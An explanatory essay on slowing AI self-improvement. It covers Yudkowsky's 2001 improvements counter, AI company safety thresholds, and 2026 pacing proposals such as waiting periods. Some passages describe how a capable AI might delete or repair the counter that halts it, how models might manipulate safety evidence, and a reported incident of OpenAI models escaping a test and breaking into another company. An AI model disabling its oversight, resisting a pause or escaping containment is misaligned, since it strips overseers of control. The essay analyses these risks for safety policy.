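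Yudkowsky's 2001 plan also relied on the AI to help. He expected a more intelligent AI to apply more intelligence to learning Friendliness, provided it wanted to learn. An automated alignment researcher needs a similar motivation, because it has to report its results honestly and try to make its successor safe. People therefore still need to solve enough of the problem to trust the first AI researcher before it starts work, though they don't yet need to solve enough to trust a superintelligence.

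The strongest result for such plans in 2026 is Anthropic's April experiment, in which Claude agents did far better than two human researchers on the problem of weak models supervising strong ones. The agents cost roughly $22 an hour. This counts against the claim that computing power cannot help with alignment, since a laboratory with more computers could run more agents.

But the researchers could score the agents' work only because they already had the correct answers. When the strong model is more intelligent than anyone who can check it, there may be no correct answers to compare its work against. The method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, which is a small example of what worries Yudkowsky and Soares, although here the researchers could see the failure and try again.

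If three AI reviewers each independently caught a third of all serious errors in an AI's work, roughly Anthropic's estimate for Claude on past website bugs, together they would catch about 70%. But copies of the same model probably miss many of the same errors, so three copies might do little better than one. Shared blind spots matter even more for alignment, where the reviewers could have the same fault they are looking for.

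The plan also needs alignment research to keep pace with AI development. Suppose alignment needs six more years of research at the present rate, and the critical AI is also six years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, they still finish together, in three years. If it doubles the speed of AI development but makes alignment research only 1.3 times as fast, the critical AI arrives in three years and the alignment work takes about four years and seven months. People could close the gap by moving researchers and computers to alignment or by slowing AI development.

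The second case is a danger because AI tends to help most with work that is easy to check. Developers can quickly see whether new code makes a model cheaper to run, but they may have to build a superintelligence to learn whether an alignment method works on one. Soares and Yudkowsky want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, while supporters of automated research hope weaker systems will give enough warning. Neither side can yet say how much alignment work an AI could do before it became so dangerous that the work had to be finished already.

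## Triggers for slowing self-improvement

Nobody can confirm a hard takeoff until the AI is clearly beyond human intelligence, and by then it may be too late to correct the AI's goals. A safeguard therefore has to act earlier, on a warning sign that may be false. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever an AI improves unusually fast, and one in a thousand of these bursts would grow into a takeoff. If each alarm stops work for a day, a laboratory loses about 1,000 working days for every takeoff it catches. That loss is worth accepting if an uncontrolled takeoff could kill everyone. But the staff will probably see hundreds of false alarms before a real one, and they may well switch the alarm off.

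### Counting improvements

In his 2001 book on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", a temporary slowdown that lets the programmers catch up with the AI. The simplest version is a counter and a rule, which any programmer could add even to a very primitive self-improving system.

His example is a system built roughly like Eurisko. It adds one to the counter whenever it creates or refines a heuristic, successfully adjusts a parameter or makes a discovery. On an average day it makes 1,000 such improvements. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, it pages the programmers, saves its state and shuts down.

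The system checks the count at every improvement, which takes almost no computing power. If it checked only hourly and began making 50,000 improvements a minute just after a check, it would make 3 million before the next one, more than eight years of normal work. With a check at every improvement, it would stop after a minute.

Yudkowsky also described a more general version, which counts the improvements that no programmer has validated, however long they take to build up. A programmer validates improvements by pressing a button that means everything looked all right as of half an hour ago, which removes them from the count. If the programmers do this every evening, the count seldom gets far above 1,000. If the system speeds up to 10,000 improvements an hour while they watch, they can keep pressing the button and let it run. They can also take a two-week holiday, since the system would make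 only about 14,000 improvements at its normal pace. If a surge took the count to 50,000 while they were away, the system would stop until they came back.

He thought an immediate shutdown was too extreme, so in this version the system only stops trying to improve itself at 50,000 improvements. The rule allows another 1,000 because some learning may happen automatically. At 51,000, the system saves its state and shuts down. It might also send the programmers an early message at 10,000.

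Yudkowsky expected almost every alert to be a false alarm, because most bursts of improvement peter out. He still thought the alerts were useful, because if even one burst led to rapid improvement, it would be better for the programmers to be present than for it to happen unsupervised overnight.

The counter's main weakness is that it measures the number of improvements, not their quality. A new way of learning that makes the system ten times as capable adds one to the count, the same as a slightly better parameter. An AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements would never set off the alarm. Yudkowsky knew this and claimed only that the counter gave 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort, figures that were a guess.

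Validation can also become a formality. At 10,000 improvements an hour, a programmer who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 28 hours to check one hour's work. In practice, the programmer would look at a few and approve them all.

The quality of improvements matters more for present-day systems, which tend to improve in fewer and larger steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds in about two weeks, or fewer than six a day. At that rate, Yudkowsky's limit of fifty normal days of work would be just under 300 rounds, so the whole experiment, with all its gains, would have ended well before the alarm. At a large AI company, the most important step is usually a new model, which a counter might record as one improvement.

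### Why the AI has to agree

The counter is safest while the AI is too limited to notice it. An AI that was starting to tidy its own code might mistake the counter for a bug and delete it. Yudkowsky hoped the alarm would go off well before the AI could rewrite all its code, so that the programmers could come in the next morning and add an explanation before restarting the AI.

A more mature AI would notice that it had been off for eight hours, or that something had disabled its self-improvement. It might reasonably treat this as a fault to repair, since improving itself helps it achieve its goals. Yudkowsky concluded that beyond a certain point the AI has to see how the safeguard serves its own goals.

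He suggested that a Friendly AI would want to improve itself because it expects a better version to be more Friendly. The programmers would give it a reason to slow down by telling it that too much improvement without outside guidance could make it less Friendly. As unwatched changes pile up, making more of them becomes undesirable by the AI's own standards. In his illustration, the value the AI places on further growth falls from +1,000 to −100 at 50,000 unvalidated improvements, and to −10,000 at 51,000. The lower value applies only to new improvements, because otherwise the AI might try to undo everything it had learned and return to infancy.

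An AI that understood this would have a reason to tell the programmers if improvements were building up in some obscure part of its code, even if the count looked normal. For a fairly young AI, Yudkowsky also wanted a backup in ordinary code that would shut the AI down at 51,050 if its goals failed to do so. He thought the backup was acceptable only if the AI, on discovering it later, would agree that its younger self had been unreliable enough to need one.

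Relying on an AI to slow its own self-improvement is somewhat circular. Yudkowsky believed that an AI able to work out for itself why to slow down would usually have enough Friendliness structure to handle a takeoff at any speed, so slowing down would add only a margin of safety. A controlled ascent is most useful for an AI that accepts that its goals may be wrong and can follow a request to wait, but would not think to wait on its own. It is hard to say how long an AI would stay at that stage.

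The delay also has to be temporary. Yudkowsky doubted that any sensible set of goals could justify a permanent delay, or a series of short delays that the AI recognised as loss of nerve. Once the AI can predict whatever its programmers would say, it gains little by waiting for them to say it. Until then, he wanted the AI to understand that its simulation of the programmers was too uncertain to replace them.

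### Needing input and accepting it

An AI that stops to ask for guidance can still fall within the 2001 definition, which excludes only self-improvement that *requires* significant human input. If the programmers just glance at the log and press the button, they give the AI permission to continue but don't help it improve. Waiting for them slows the AI down, but it could have kept improving without them.

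An AI might need people to correct its idea of Friendliness and still be able to become more intelligent without them. This AI could be in a hard takeoff, because the definition concerns only the increase in intelligence. A controlled ascent is most valuable for an AI like this, because it can become powerful without the human help it needs to be safe.

A harder case is an AI that would wait forever rather than resume without an answer. If nobody ever answers, whether it was in a hard takeoff depends on whether one judges by the outcome or by what the AI was able to do. Yudkowsky's wording allows both readings, since he wrote about asking an AI to hold off on a takeoff and about slowing one that had already begun.

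If an AI company's models wait for a person to approve each important step, its research may look dependent on human skill when only a company rule keeps people involved. The company could change that rule in an afternoon, but removing a real dependence on human skill might take years.

### The companies' thresholds

AI companies have policies that tie safeguards to what their models can do or how fast progress is. The table lists the self-improvement thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025).

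| Threshold | Trigger | What it measures | What must be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Acceleration of people's work | Adequate security and safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model can fully automate AI research. Signs are a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Autonomy and capability, or acceleration | Safeguards during development, even if no release is planned. Development halts until OpenAI has specified them |
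| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Autonomy | A risk report, with outside review if the public version omits a lot. Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress is at twice its earlier pace, or the company expects it to be, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further | Acceleration | The same |
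| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Acceleration | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Autonomy | The same, with stricter security |

None of the thresholds in the table is a test for a hard takeoff. A model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff would come close to meeting the 2001 condition about human input, but its improvement might still stall below human intelligence in other fields. AI might also double the pace of progress while people remained essential.

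Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and a doubled pace would make it 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet this definition. Anthropic compares the pace with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.

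Under the July revision, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI doubles the rate of progress but a chip shortage halves it, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic reasons that progress will probably continue at a steady rate if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution. But if the shortage ended, the pace could double almost at once, even with no improvement in the models. A trigger that measured AI's contribution separately would give more warning, although that contribution is much harder to estimate. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

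Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not automatically stop AI development. The company plans to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models' behaviour, and pursue ambitious security research. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. They say a developer should make a strong argument that its models don't have dangerous goals and that nobody, including state-backed thieves and the developer's own chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. The evidence has to meet a high standard because the models may have produced much of it and might have manipulated it. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if its competitors do not.

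### Slowing down without an alarm

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint control by industry and democratic governments over the pace of AI, and cooperation with China on safety. By October Anthropic, his company, had started to plan for pace as a separate problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepts in its roadmap that rules on the speed of research may be needed alongside rules against releasing dangerous models.

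On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. The exact terms, quoted in the blogger Manton Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), apply the wait to research on the capabilities of future models and let the company use the new model for other work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model.

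Unlike Yudkowsky's counter, a waiting period does not depend on noticing anything alarming, so it applies to every model. With a 14-day wait, a chain in which each model helps build the next can have at most 26 links in a year, however fast the models work. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. A waiting period therefore rules out a runaway in which the time per feedback loop shrinks towards zero.

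A 14-day wait before using a new model for research causes little delay if the model is only slightly faster, because Anthropic's older models can continue the research in the meantime. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the old ones need 14 days for work that it would finish in 12.7, so the company loses little more than a day. If the new model would double the speed, the company loses a week. The wait also does little to slow research that is already fast, since each model can be held back only once. A stronger argument for the wait is that it gives people two weeks to study the new model before it influences its successor, though it is doubtful that they can find a well-hidden fault in that time.

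OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, used together with other tests.

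These limits address the level of intelligence, while Amodei's wait addresses the speed of the loop, so an AI that improved slowly could exceed OpenAI's limits without breaking a speed limit. But perplexity has a weakness similar to that of the improvements counter. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. An AI could therefore become much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same.

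### Too late, or too easy to relax

Triggers based on acceleration may respond too late. OpenAI's sign is a fivefold pace that lasts for several months. If that means three, the company will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate by the time the condition is met. If the pace is rising, even more progress happens during the delay. Suppose a laboratory progresses at twice its normal pace for three months and four times for the next three. An index that takes six months to show the change would show it only after the laboratory had made 18 months' worth of normal progress. The dispute over whether Anthropic's July models had already doubled the pace shows that such a delay is realistic.

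However, a company does not have to wait for proof. Anthropic's wording covers a doubling that it expects, and OpenAI can act on a superhuman research agent before progress has sped up. A cybersecurity case shows how this might work. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model had Critical abilities in cyberattacks, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this "preliminary evidence" as one reason OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training.

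The other reason was an attack in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. That episode is less reassuring about thresholds, because people can argue about whether a written threshold has been crossed even after something has gone badly wrong. The company that would have to stop is also the one that interprets the threshold. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

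Competition gives companies a reason to weaken their triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence other developers.

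Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model has good safety measures, and it promises to match them. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is probably when a company would be most tempted to continue. Anthropic states that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

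A company can also drop a threshold as its models approach it. Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Version 3.4 has no such threshold, although it allows that earlier ones with lighter requirements may be sensible. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since the judgement had become more subjective than it liked, but the change removed an early warning at about the time its models might have triggered it.

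OpenAI's policy has a similar exception. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its requirements quietly, but the company itself would decide whether it had met them.

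The companies can reply that they have slowed down even when it put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, and Diario TI reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These pauses are better evidence than any policy document that competitive pressure does not always prevent a slowdown. But each company chose when to stop and when to resume. With Yudkowsky's counter, the system stopped automatically and someone had to decide to let it continue. A waiting period that the company cannot waive works the same way.

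A law could take that choice away from the companies. Amodei proposes letting public agencies or licensed outside testers block a model's training or release. OpenAI's essay relies on standards agreed between laboratories, but does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke them.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that it has enough force. Thezvi argues that a company determined to game a risk report could probably do so, and that companies have already fallen short of their commitments to outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators the same access as employees but have not given it in full, partly to protect trade secrets. An outside evaluator who cannot see how a model was trained may have to take the company's word for whether a trigger has gone off.
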